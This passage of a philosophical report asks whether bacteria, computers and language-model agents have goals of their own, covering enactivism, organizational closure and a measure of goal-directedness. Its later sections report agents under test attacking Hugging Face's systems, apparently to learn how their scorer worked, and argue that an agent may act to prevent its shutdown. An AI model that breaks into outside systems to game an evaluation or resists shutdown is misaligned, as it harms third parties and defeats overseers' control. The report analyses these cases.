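Villalobos and Dewhurst think this reflects what users want from computers, not what a computer has to be. They imagine a mobile Turing machine whose computations run on chemical energy and help it find more. They cautiously say that such a machine would have some degree of precariousness, or something close to it.

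They conclude that a computer can meet enactivism's criteria for autonomy, though they present the precarious machine only as a conceptual possibility. They leave open whether such a machine would have norms or purposes. They do not claim that computers have minds or experiences, or that brains are computers, and they note that enactivists may have other reasons, such as the role of experience, for denying that a mind is a computer.

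Enactivists have also objected to computation because they take it to involve representations. *Why post-cognitivism does not (necessarily) entail anti-computationalism* (2017), a companion paper, replies that this confuses the two, since some theories of computation don't involve representation. The 1s in the small machine, for example, need not stand for anything.

If Villalobos and Dewhurst are right, enactivists must either accept that a computer which met their criteria would have purposes of its own, or say what organisms have that such a computer would lack.

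Some theorists could accept that a computer might have purposes. *A Matter of Time* (2026) treats organizational closure as independent of what a system is made of, and proposes to study how different degrees and kinds of closure support different degrees and kinds of agency. But if a loop between energy and computation is enough for a little agency, we may already own machines that have it. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, uses computation to find its charging dock, where it gets the energy to keep running.

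Enactivists cannot easily rule out all programs from the start, because Varela, Thompson and Rosch offered a simulation called Bittorio as an example of autonomy in *The Embodied Mind*. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026), in *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?*, describe Bittorio as a closed ring of simple units that follow a fixed rule. The ring changes its pattern in response to only some sequences of disturbances.

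### Making the parts

The most direct reply to Villalobos and Dewhurst is that their machine has the wrong kind of closure. Its sensing and moving form a closed loop, but it writes symbols and does not produce its own head or control unit. *The Minary Primitive of Computational Autopoiesis* (2026) classes most traditional computation with car factories, which make cars rather than more factories.

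This reply protects the argument based on the cell's self-production, but not everything Thompson says about animals. Villalobos and Dewhurst chose the loop of sensing and moving because Thompson uses it to explain why a nervous system is autonomous. An enactivist who says that only production makes a system autonomous has to give up that explanation.

The reply also leaves open what to say about a computer that did make its own parts, such as a robot with a workshop that could replace every component of both the robot and the workshop. Nobody has built one, but the idea of computation doesn't rule it out. Enactivists could accept that this robot had purposes without conceding much, because those purposes would come from its producing itself and not from its computing.

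### When the power fails

In *Every body's gotta eat*, Nave (2022) finds a further difference by looking at what happens when a system stops. The example is the control centre near Reading that keeps Britain's electricity grid at a steady 400 kilovolts. When demand rises, the centre can have a power station in Snowdonia generate more electricity by releasing water from high on a mountain. The centre itself runs on electricity, so if it failed to balance the grid, backup generators would keep it going for a time and then it would stop. Its activity therefore helps secure the energy it needs, much like that of Villalobos and Dewhurst's mobile machine.

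After a long blackout, the centre's transistors and copper wires would still be there, and it would resume work when the power returned. A cell's enzymes and membrane break down unless the cell keeps renewing them, which it can do only while they work. Nave concludes that a cell depends on its activity to exist, whereas the centre depends on its activity only to stay active.

Both sides face awkward cases. Laboratories store many bacteria by freeze-drying them, which almost stops their metabolism. Their parts can still last for years, and many of the bacteria revive in water and nutrients. A dried bacterium is somewhat like the control centre in a blackout. Nave could answer that drying only slows the decay, and that a bacterium in its normal surroundings can't pause in this way. Enactivists would still have to decide whether the dried bacterium has purposes.

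Some things in a computer last only while they are active. The usual kind of working memory stores each 0 or 1 as a tiny electric charge that soon leaks away, so circuits have to keep rewriting it. When the power goes off, the pattern disappears. But the chips remain, and the rewriting goes on whatever the program is calculating, so an ordinary program does not keep itself in existence this way.

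### Fixed parts and fixed rules

Nave also objects to describing an organism as a set of fixed parts that follow fixed rules. The small Turing machine fits this description. Its tape, position and state change as it runs, but its table of rules never does. Enzymes are the nearest thing a cell has to such a table, because they help determine which reactions take place. But the reactions also make the enzymes, and a cell makes different ones at different times. Nave adds that organisms' possible behaviours change in ways nobody could list in advance, so no fixed equations can capture every course a life might take.

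A computer can change its own program if the program is on the tape. The table that lets it read programs stays fixed, but cells also work within fixed laws of chemistry. A critic could therefore say that organisms and machines differ only in how much stays fixed. Nave could reply that a computer which rewrites its program still has the same circuits, whereas a cell that stops making an enzyme eventually loses part of its body.

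Nave acknowledges that showing how organisms differ from machines does not show that organisms have purposes. Enactivists usually define autonomy as closure among precarious processes. Nave thinks this definition misses how a cell's structure and activity depend on each other, and prefers closure of constraints. A system with this closure must keep finding energy to rebuild the structures it consists of, and Nave holds that only such a system truly has its own existence as its goal. Deflationists would dispute that last step.

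Nave mainly criticizes an attempt to combine enactivism with a computational theory of the brain. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle describes a living thing as something that stays within a characteristic range of states or, equivalently, avoids statistically surprising ones. Its supporters connect it to the theory that brains constantly predict sensory input. Nave objects that the principle applies to pendulums as well as people, since a pendulum also returns to its usual state after a push. Its defenders must then either treat talk of purposes as a convenient way of describing things or attribute purposes to nearly everything.

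Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands are more favourable. They regard active inference, which applies Friston's principle to perception and action, as largely a synthesis of enactivism and older computational theories. But when they compare the theories, they list active inference as including norms but not teleology, so on their reading the synthesis does not give enactivists the purposes they want.

They also find a regress in enactivism itself. Enactivists say that an adaptive organism evaluates its own condition and changes accordingly. If the evaluation is another change in the organism's structure, that change seems to need evaluating too, and so on without end. An enactivist can stop the regress by denying that evaluation is a separate step. On this view, a bacterium that tumbles when the sugar level falls evaluates its situation by tumbling. But this brings back the deflationist's question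 of why tumbling counts as an evaluation and not just a response.

### Whether a computer can capture closure

Some theorists defend the contrast between organisms and computers by arguing that closure cannot be computed. Villalobos and Dewhurst set this argument aside because whether a computer can simulate a cell is a separate question from whether it can itself be autonomous.

The argument goes back to the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who thought that in a living system every component that makes something must itself be a product of the system. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) gives his idea as three equations:

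```
B = f(A)
f = Φ(B)
Φ = β(f)
```

A is raw material, and f is the metabolism that turns it into B. Φ is a repair process that makes f from B, and β makes Φ from f. Something must then make β, something else must make that, and so on. Rosen avoided this regress by letting B, which the system already makes, take the place of β and make Φ from f.

*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) cites a result that autopoietic systems are a special case of Rosen's systems. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands report a proposal that no Turing machine can simulate either kind. But *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* reports a solution to Rosen's equations in the lambda calculus, a notation for functions that is equivalent in power to Turing machines. In this notation, the same expression can be both a function and the input to a function. Similarly, a program that translates other programs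 can translate itself. The kind of circularity in Rosen's equations therefore doesn't by itself make a system impossible for a Turing machine to simulate.

*A heterogenetic theory of living systems* (2026) finds a common mathematical form in the accounts of closure given by Maturana and Varela, Rosen, and Montévil and Mossio. In each account, closure is a fixed point, something a procedure leaves unchanged, as squaring 1 gives 1. Computers can find many fixed points. The paper adds that the possibilities open to living things change over time, an idea that is closer to Nave's objection and harder to express in a fixed set of equations.

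Rubin and colleagues make a more careful claim. They call closure "non-computable", meaning that no step-by-step manipulation of symbols can fully capture how a system produces the conditions of its own existence. This does not rule out simulating living things on a computer. They compare their claim to Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove, though they say they are not deducing the biological claim from the logical one. They still have to say what a perfect simulation of a cell would leave out. If they answer that it would not produce a real membrane, that does not distinguish cells from flames, because a simulated flame does not melt real wax either.

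Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands, citing Villalobos and Dewhurst in support, think that computation can describe autonomy. But they distinguish describing a system by computation from saying that it computes. An engineer can calculate how a governor will regulate a steam engine's speed, though the governor does no calculating. They conjecture that real agency, the capacity to decide, needs something that no algorithm describes.

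One of their examples is an earlier experiment in which Husbands and other researchers used simulated evolution to design robot controllers directly on a chip. The controllers relied on peculiarities of the particular hardware and worked much worse on another part of the same chip. Simplified circuits and algorithms based on detailed analysis failed to reproduce their behaviour. This failure does not show that every algorithm would fail. The controllers were also machines, so if they did exploit something beyond computation, doing so is not unique to organisms.

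Even a proof that organisms do something no computer can calculate would not show that they have purposes. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands treat radioactive decay as evidence that some physical events are not computable, yet nobody thinks that uranium has purposes.

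## Language-model agents and the goals people ascribe to them

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack and wrote in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that it "seemed primarily motivated by" understanding how the test's automated scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers.

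METR's conclusion reads like a detective's conclusion about a burglar's motive. It could be wrong, and it has consequences that someone could check, at least in principle. If it is right, putting the answers out of reach would not have prevented the attack, but giving the agents a full description of the scorer might have. Most people think a burglar's motive is more than a pattern in what he would do in various circumstances. Whether the agents had more than such a pattern depends on what it takes to have a purpose.

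### What the agent is and what keeps it running

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Another program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) explains how engineers train a model. They start with random numerical parameters, run the model on existing text, and compare its probabilities with the token that came next. They then change every parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this an enormous number of times. In further training, they reward answers that people or other models rate highly. The parameters then stay fixed while people use the model.

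Engineers turn a model into an agent by putting it in a loop with an instruction and some tools. When the model's output contains a command in an agreed format, the surrounding program carries it out, for instance by searching the web or running code, and adds the result to the text. The loop continues until the output marks the task as finished or the agent reaches a limit. Engineers may also let the agent keep notes, prompt it to make plans and check its work, or have several agents exchange messages. Barandiaran and Almendros compare the bare model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs.

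The agent keeps running because a data centre powers and cools the chips it runs on, staff replace hardware that fails, and a program keeps calling the model. The chips work just as well when the agent does its task badly. The model's parameters are stored in a file, which remains when a run stops and which many runs can use at once. It is therefore unclear whether the motive in METR's sentence belongs to the file, a single run, or all the runs that took part in the attack.

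### The deflationist reading

A deflationist can treat METR's sentence as Maturana and Varela treated sentences about cells. At each step, the text so far and the model's parameters determine the probabilities of the next token. The observer adds another state, in which the agents understand the scorer, and uses it to explain this process. That may be the best short description of what happened, but on this view the purpose exists only in the observer's description.

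Unlike any bacterium, many of these agents write out their reasoning before they act, and the text may include statements about what they are trying to achieve. A deflationist can say that these statements are only more output, which people read as reports of a purpose. But the same could be said of a person who states her goals, since her brain also produces sentences mechanically. A deflationist who accepts the person's report and rejects the agent's has to explain the difference.

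### Enactivists on language models

Barandiaran and Almendros do explain it, using three conditions for agency that Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde set out in 2009:

1. Individuality: the system produces or at least sustains itself, and so distinguishes itself from its surroundings.
2. Normativity: what the system needs in order to continue gives it norms, and it is sensitive to them.
3. Interactional asymmetry: the system regulates its exchanges with its surroundings according to these norms, which makes it the source of what it does.

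A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. A hospital patient who lies still while a nurse looks after him meets the first two, but their interaction doesn't meet the third, because the nurse's work serves his norms but isn't his own action.

Barandiaran and Almendros argue that language models fail the first condition because people build and maintain them, and because the hardware is unaffected by what it calculates. They argue that models fail the second because nothing a model does holds off its own decay, and because training reduces error by a standard that engineers chose. The two authors also say that a model can often find a mistake in its answer when asked, but never does so otherwise. This evidence is now weaker, since models trained to reason at length often correct earlier steps without a new prompt, but the argument doesn't depend on it. Training made such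 corrections likely, and an enactivist can say that the model still has nothing to lose if it fails to make them.

It is less clear whether language models meet the third condition. A bare model only responds to a prompt, but when it runs in a loop, its earlier outputs become part of what it responds to next. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that this makes the model somewhat more the source of its behaviour. An agent that works unattended for days meets the condition better than the chatbots they mainly discuss.

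They still criticize what they call "deflationary" accounts, which belittle language models as, for example, "stochastic parrots". (A deflationist, as this report uses the word elsewhere, need not belittle anything.) They point out that a physicist could also describe a human being as a collection of random processes, and that what matters is how the processes are organized. They call a model "purpose-structured" because it learned from text that people wrote for purposes, and "purpose-bounded" because later training keeps its output within limits that people find intelligible. On this view, the agents' behaviour had the form of an attempt to understand the scorer, though the agents were not attempting anything.

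This conclusion depends on the argument from self-production. If that argument fails to show that bacteria have norms, the conditions still distinguish bacteria from language models, but they no longer separate things that have goals from things that don't.

Barandiaran and Almendros also allow norms that do not come from metabolism. A person's habits sustain one another and form an identity, and someone who identifies as a philosopher acts on norms that come from being one. An agent that keeps notes might have something similar. Suppose one of its notes recommends checking every calculation twice. Each time the agent reads the note, it checks its work, finds an error and copies the recommendation, which would otherwise be lost, into its new notes. The pattern helps to sustain itself, as a habit does. An enactivist could answer that practice changes a person's brain, whereas the notes do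 not change the model's parameters. Even so, it is easier to deny that the agent has a metabolism than to deny that it has a slight identity of this sort. Barandiaran and Almendros leave open whether digital systems could one day be agents.

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, holds that organisms can set their own goals because they manufacture themselves, whereas an algorithm's goals always come from outside. Engineers specify a language model's task indirectly, through data and training, which makes this harder to see, but he thinks the task is still theirs. He adds that an algorithm spends no energy on staying in existence. People can store, erase and reload it without affecting how well it works. Nobody can separate a cell's "software" from its "hardware" in this way, because the enzymes that read its genes are themselves products of those genes.

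The claim about where goals come from is weaker than the claim about self-production. Breeders and trainers gave a sheepdog its eagerness to herd, but few people would deny that the eagerness is the dog's own. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that a genuine agent can make external norms its own. If a goal that came from outside can still belong to the dog, Jaeger has to say that the dog's self-maintaining body makes the difference, and his argument then rests on self-production alone.

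A related argument, made in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is that an organism's needs determine which of the countless similarities between things are relevant to it. A language model imitates patterns in what people have written and, according to the paper, cannot evaluate its own output without some external signal. Jaeger similarly says that everything in an algorithm's world is equally relevant until somebody supplies a target. Yet an agent given a vague instruction and a thousand files will often open the relevant ones. Either relevance does not require needs, or the model's sense of relevance comes from the people who wrote its training text. An enactivist will choose the second explanation and can support it with the idea of a purpose-structured system.

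*Incorporating Machine-Others* (2026) argues that language models are not true participants in language, so the human in a conversation has to do more to keep it meaningful. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) uses the term "agency-loaning" for users lending direction to a model that has no will of its own.

These descriptions fit a conversation better than an unattended run, in which nobody directs the agent from one reply to the next. A defender could say that people supplied the direction in advance, through the instruction and the training text. But that direction can lead to actions that none of those people intended, such as the attack on Hugging Face, which nobody had asked the agents to carry out.

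### Whether the agent's parts have functions

On the organizational account, a part has a function only if it helps maintain the system that produces it, as a heart does. A language-model agent's search tool and notes help with its task, but they do not help maintain the chips it runs on, and engineers made the search tool. The search tool has a function only in the sense that a corkscrew does, because somebody made it for a use.

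One could apply the account to a larger system, the company that trains and runs a model. Customers pay to use the model, and their money pays for more electricity and staff. If the company counts as a self-maintaining organization, the model may have a function within it, as a heart does in a body. But a heart doesn't want to pump, so having a function would not give the model a goal. The function would also be something like earning revenue, and attacking another company presumably didn't contribute to that.

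The selected-effects account leads to a different answer. Training keeps parameter changes because of their effects, somewhat as natural selection keeps traits. If engineers rewarded high scores, a defender could say that parts of the resulting network have the function of producing high scores, even by means the engineers would have forbidden. As with organisms, the standard for whether those parts work properly would come from their history, not from self-production.

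### Goals that predict behaviour

Someone playing against a chess program usually predicts its moves by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this taking the intentional stance, which means treating a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires to predict what it will do. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) classes him with Donald Davidson as an interpretationist, someone who thinks that to have beliefs and desires is to behave in ways that others can interpret as rational given those beliefs and desires. Dennett wrote that a system whose behaviour we can predict well this way is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

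On this view, METR's sentence is true if ascribing that motive predicts the agents' behaviour well. A deflationist can agree that the ascription is useful but deny that this makes it true. An enactivist will say that the view ignores whether anything matters to the system.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It measures how much better than chance one can predict a system's decisions by supposing that it pursues a given goal. The calculation has four steps:

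1. Choose the decisions to explain and a possible goal, which assigns a value to each outcome.
2. For each level of success that is possible, find the behaviour that reaches it and is otherwise as random as possible. This allows for systems that pursue the goal badly.
3. Among these behaviours, find the one that best predicts what the system actually does.
4. Subtract the score for pure guessing.

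In symbols:

```
MEG = max over q of  E[ Σ ( log q(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ]
```

Here d is a decision, s is what the system can observe when it makes the decision, and n is the number of options. The sum runs over all decisions, q is any of the behaviours from step 2, and E is the average over what the system actually does.

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right and goes towards it 80 percent of the time. The best prediction gives a probability of 0.8 to moving towards the cheese:

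```
Best prediction:   0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2  =  −0.50
Guessing:          ln 0.5                       =  −0.69
MEG:               −0.50 − (−0.69)              =   0.19
```

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is equally predictable from the value of the outcomes. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make such scores negative.

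MacDermott and colleagues also tested the measure on simulated agents that had to cross a small grid without being blown off a cliff. The scores fell as the agents' moves became more random. The scores for the official goal also fell when they enlarged the target area. The agents still pursued that goal optimally, but success was easier and so was weaker evidence of a goal. The scores stayed high when a program searched for whichever goal fitted best. The agents always headed for the nearest target squares, so "reach those squares" predicted their moves better than the official goal did.

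The measure also does not reliably separate means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's decisions can affect an outcome only through some intermediate step, the system scores at least as high for the step as for the outcome. If the agents could improve their results only by learning about the scorer, they would look at least as directed at learning about it as at getting good results. A high score for learning about the scorer would therefore not show whether that was their goal or a means to better results.

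Applying MEG to a real language-model agent would be difficult because it requires running many alternative behaviours in the same environment, and the answer depends on which outcomes one measures. MacDermott and colleagues say there would be little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces, because any system that always does the same thing in the same circumstances is maximally directed at its own actions.

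*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates being unable to do something from not trying. It uses simple subtasks to estimate what a model can do, then tests how fully the model uses those abilities in a larger task. For example, if a model could take accurate measurements but stopped after one when the task required many, the poor result would count against its goal-directedness, not its ability.

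Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, examined a model's internal activity as well as its behaviour. They had a language-model agent navigate to a goal on grids that varied in size and number of obstacles, and compared its moves with the best possible ones. The agent did worse on harder grids, but about equally well when they changed a grid without making it harder. They found that the model's internal activity contained a rough map, with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and that the agent's moves were broadly consistent with this map. When the model reasoned before moving, its internal activity contained less information about the layout and more about the next move.

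This is better evidence than behaviour alone, because it shows that information about the goal's location was available inside the system that chose the moves. But a car's navigation system also stores a destination and calculates a route to it, and enactivists do not think it wants to arrive. On the predictive view, the map also helps predict what the system will do, but a system could have the goal without it.

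Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that either kind of evidence can measure goals objectively. They ask whether a mouse that runs through a maze to a piece of cheese wants that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. One can always make a goal more specific, and the recorded behaviour may fit many versions of it. If the maze contains no cheese, every route is equally good, so a mouse looking for cheese behaves no differently from one wandering about. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness measures only how well a system fits the model someone is using to describe it.

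They also trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's parameters which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They acknowledge that its limitations could explain this, but think the deeper reason is that many different arrangements of parameters can do the same job. However, their networks only learned to classify points and did not pursue anything over time. Arghal and colleagues did find traces of the goal in a model's activity while it was acting.

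Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the result depends on the question asked, but this does not make the answer a matter of opinion. Once somebody has chosen the decisions, the outcomes and the candidate goal, the mouse scores 0.19 whoever does the calculation. Their argument is stronger against the claim that a system has exactly one true goal. Several goals may predict what a system does equally well, and on the predictive view, no further fact then decides between them.

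*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) accepts that the intentional stance is often helpful with language models, but finds that ascribing beliefs to them can be much harder than ascribing them to people or animals. A change of context easily changes what a model appears to believe, and a model may treat the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. An ascribed motive that predicts a model's behavior well in one run may therefore predict it badly in the next, even though the model's parameters are the same.

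The following table compares the views.

| View | Does a bacterium have goals of its own? | Does a language-model agent? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deflationist | No | No | Both are mechanisms, and observers supply the purposes |
| Enactivist | Yes | No | The bacterium's activity keeps the bacterium in existence, while people and machines outside the agent sustain it |
| Organizational | Yes, and its parts have functions | No, and its parts have only the uses people give them | The bacterium makes and repairs the parts that maintain it, and the agent does not |
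| Predictive | Yes, if ascribing them predicts its behaviour | Yes, on the same condition | Successful prediction is all that having a goal requires |

METR's statement is acceptable on all four views. The views differ on whether it states a fact about the agents beyond their tendency to behave in certain ways.

### Two tempting inferences

On the deflationist view, observers ascribe purposes to both cells and software, but neither has any. It is then literally correct that machines have goals as much as organisms do, since both have none. But someone who hears this will usually assume that organisms have goals, which the deflationist denies. Concluding that machines really have goals requires the further premise that successfully ascribing a goal to something is enough for it to have one, which is Dennett's view and not Maturana's.

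Even given the comparison, some ascriptions are better than others. Supposing that a chess program wants to win helps a player predict its moves, while supposing that a stone wants to reach the ground adds nothing to what the law of gravity already predicts. A deflationist can recognize this difference without treating either purpose as real.

If taking part in language is what sets people apart, as Abramova and Villalobos think, language-model agents have a better claim to purposes than bacteria do, which reverses the enactivist ranking. To avoid this, a deflationist has to say what taking part involves beyond producing the right sentences. One possible requirement is being answerable for what one says. A person who breaks a promise may have to apologize and make amends, and will remember breaking it, whereas an agent's run may simply end after it breaks one. *Incorporating Machine-Others*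 would help the deflationist here, even though it is an enactivist paper, because it claims that language models lack true linguistic agency.

A system with no goals of its own can still do harm. Jaeger does not claim otherwise, and he worries about what existing AI does to human behaviour. But he expects algorithms to depend on people to bring about their effects in the world for the foreseeable future. He calls it "extremely unlikely" that an autonomous general intelligence, not aligned with human aims, will run free outside the computing environment that people prepared for it. The attack on Hugging Face does not refute this forecast, because the agents that carried it out were not generally intelligent by his definition, which requires a system to set its own goals. The forecast is still little reassurance, since the agents reached another company's systems without meeting that definition.

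Thompson denied that a missile guidance system has a point of view, but the missile is dangerous either way. The damage a system does depends on how it behaves and what it can reach. Barandiaran and Almendros criticize the idea that most of the risks of language models would disappear if people stopped overestimating them. They also think a genuine agent would bring an extra danger, since a system that can create its own norms could revolt.

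The absence of intrinsic goals may remove that danger, but a system can resist control without them. An agent switched off halfway through a task will normally fail to finish it, so preventing the shutdown can be a step in the task. An enactivist can consistently deny that the agent has a stake in its own survival and warn engineers that it may act to keep running. The engineers mainly need to predict when it will do so.

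Rajcic and Søgaard recommend watching agents in realistic simulations to find out what they will do, without first deciding what their goals are. They admit that a simulation is informative only if it resembles the way people will use the agents, which keeps changing. Ascribing a goal to an agent can help here, because it suggests what the agent might do in situations that nobody has simulated. That prediction may be wrong, but engineers can test it like any other.

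### An agent that pays for its own computing

Suppose an agent writes software for customers and uses the money it earns to rent the computers it runs on. When its balance falls, it takes on more work or moves to cheaper machines. If the money runs out, the provider shuts the agent down.

This agent would resemble the machine Villalobos and Dewhurst imagined, whose calculations help it find fuel. It would also come closer to Di Paolo's adaptivity than Thompson's bacterium, because it would respond to its own reserves. An enactivist who requires only that a system depend on its adaptive behaviour to stay active would have to change the verdict.

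*Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) is open to a change of this kind. It defines a form of agency for artificial systems that requires embodiment, participation in language and precariousness, all in the same continuing individual:

```
SLA(x) = embodiment(x) AND linguistic participation(x) AND precariousness(x)
```

It treats embodiment, precariousness and linguistic participation as conditions that engineers can build in and inspect. By its standards, disembodied language agents that play strategic games have only linguistic participation, while computer models of autopoiesis have embodiment and precariousness but no language. An agent that had to pay its own running costs would at least be a candidate for all three, particularly if a low balance limited what it could observe and do.

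Enactivists who insist on self-production can resist for longer the conclusion that the agent has purposes of its own. When the provider stops the agent, its parameters are still on a disk, and it can resume if somebody pays the bill. By Nave's test, its work keeps it active but does not keep it in existence. If the contract required the provider to delete every copy when the balance reached zero, the agent's existence would depend on its work. Nave could reply that a cell's enzymes break down by themselves, whereas the provider has to destroy the file.

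The agent could also pay for new chips when the old ones wear out. Jaeger would not count this as self-manufacture, because he requires the algorithm to generate its own hardware according to its own goals. He thinks this would take a computing architecture that nobody yet knows how to design, an end to the separation of hardware and software, and far more adaptable materials than engineers now have. Yet organisms sometimes need outside help to maintain themselves too. A patient with kidney failure may pay for dialysis on a machine that his body did not make. His body still builds and repairs almost everything else, while the agent buys all of its parts. If paying for the parts counts as helping to produce them, the process that maintains the agent includes chip factories and their workers, and the self-maintaining system may be the economy around the agent rather than the agent itself.

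A more basic problem is that a deletion clause in the agent's contract makes its continued existence conditional without making that existence good for it. Deletion is bad for the agent only if continuing to exist was already good for it. Similarly, a prisoner whose guards will shoot him if he stops working has a reason to work only because he already has a reason to live, which the threat did not give him. An enactivist who makes this argument about the agent should expect a deflationist to argue that running out of sugar is bad for a bacterium only if staying alive was already good for it.
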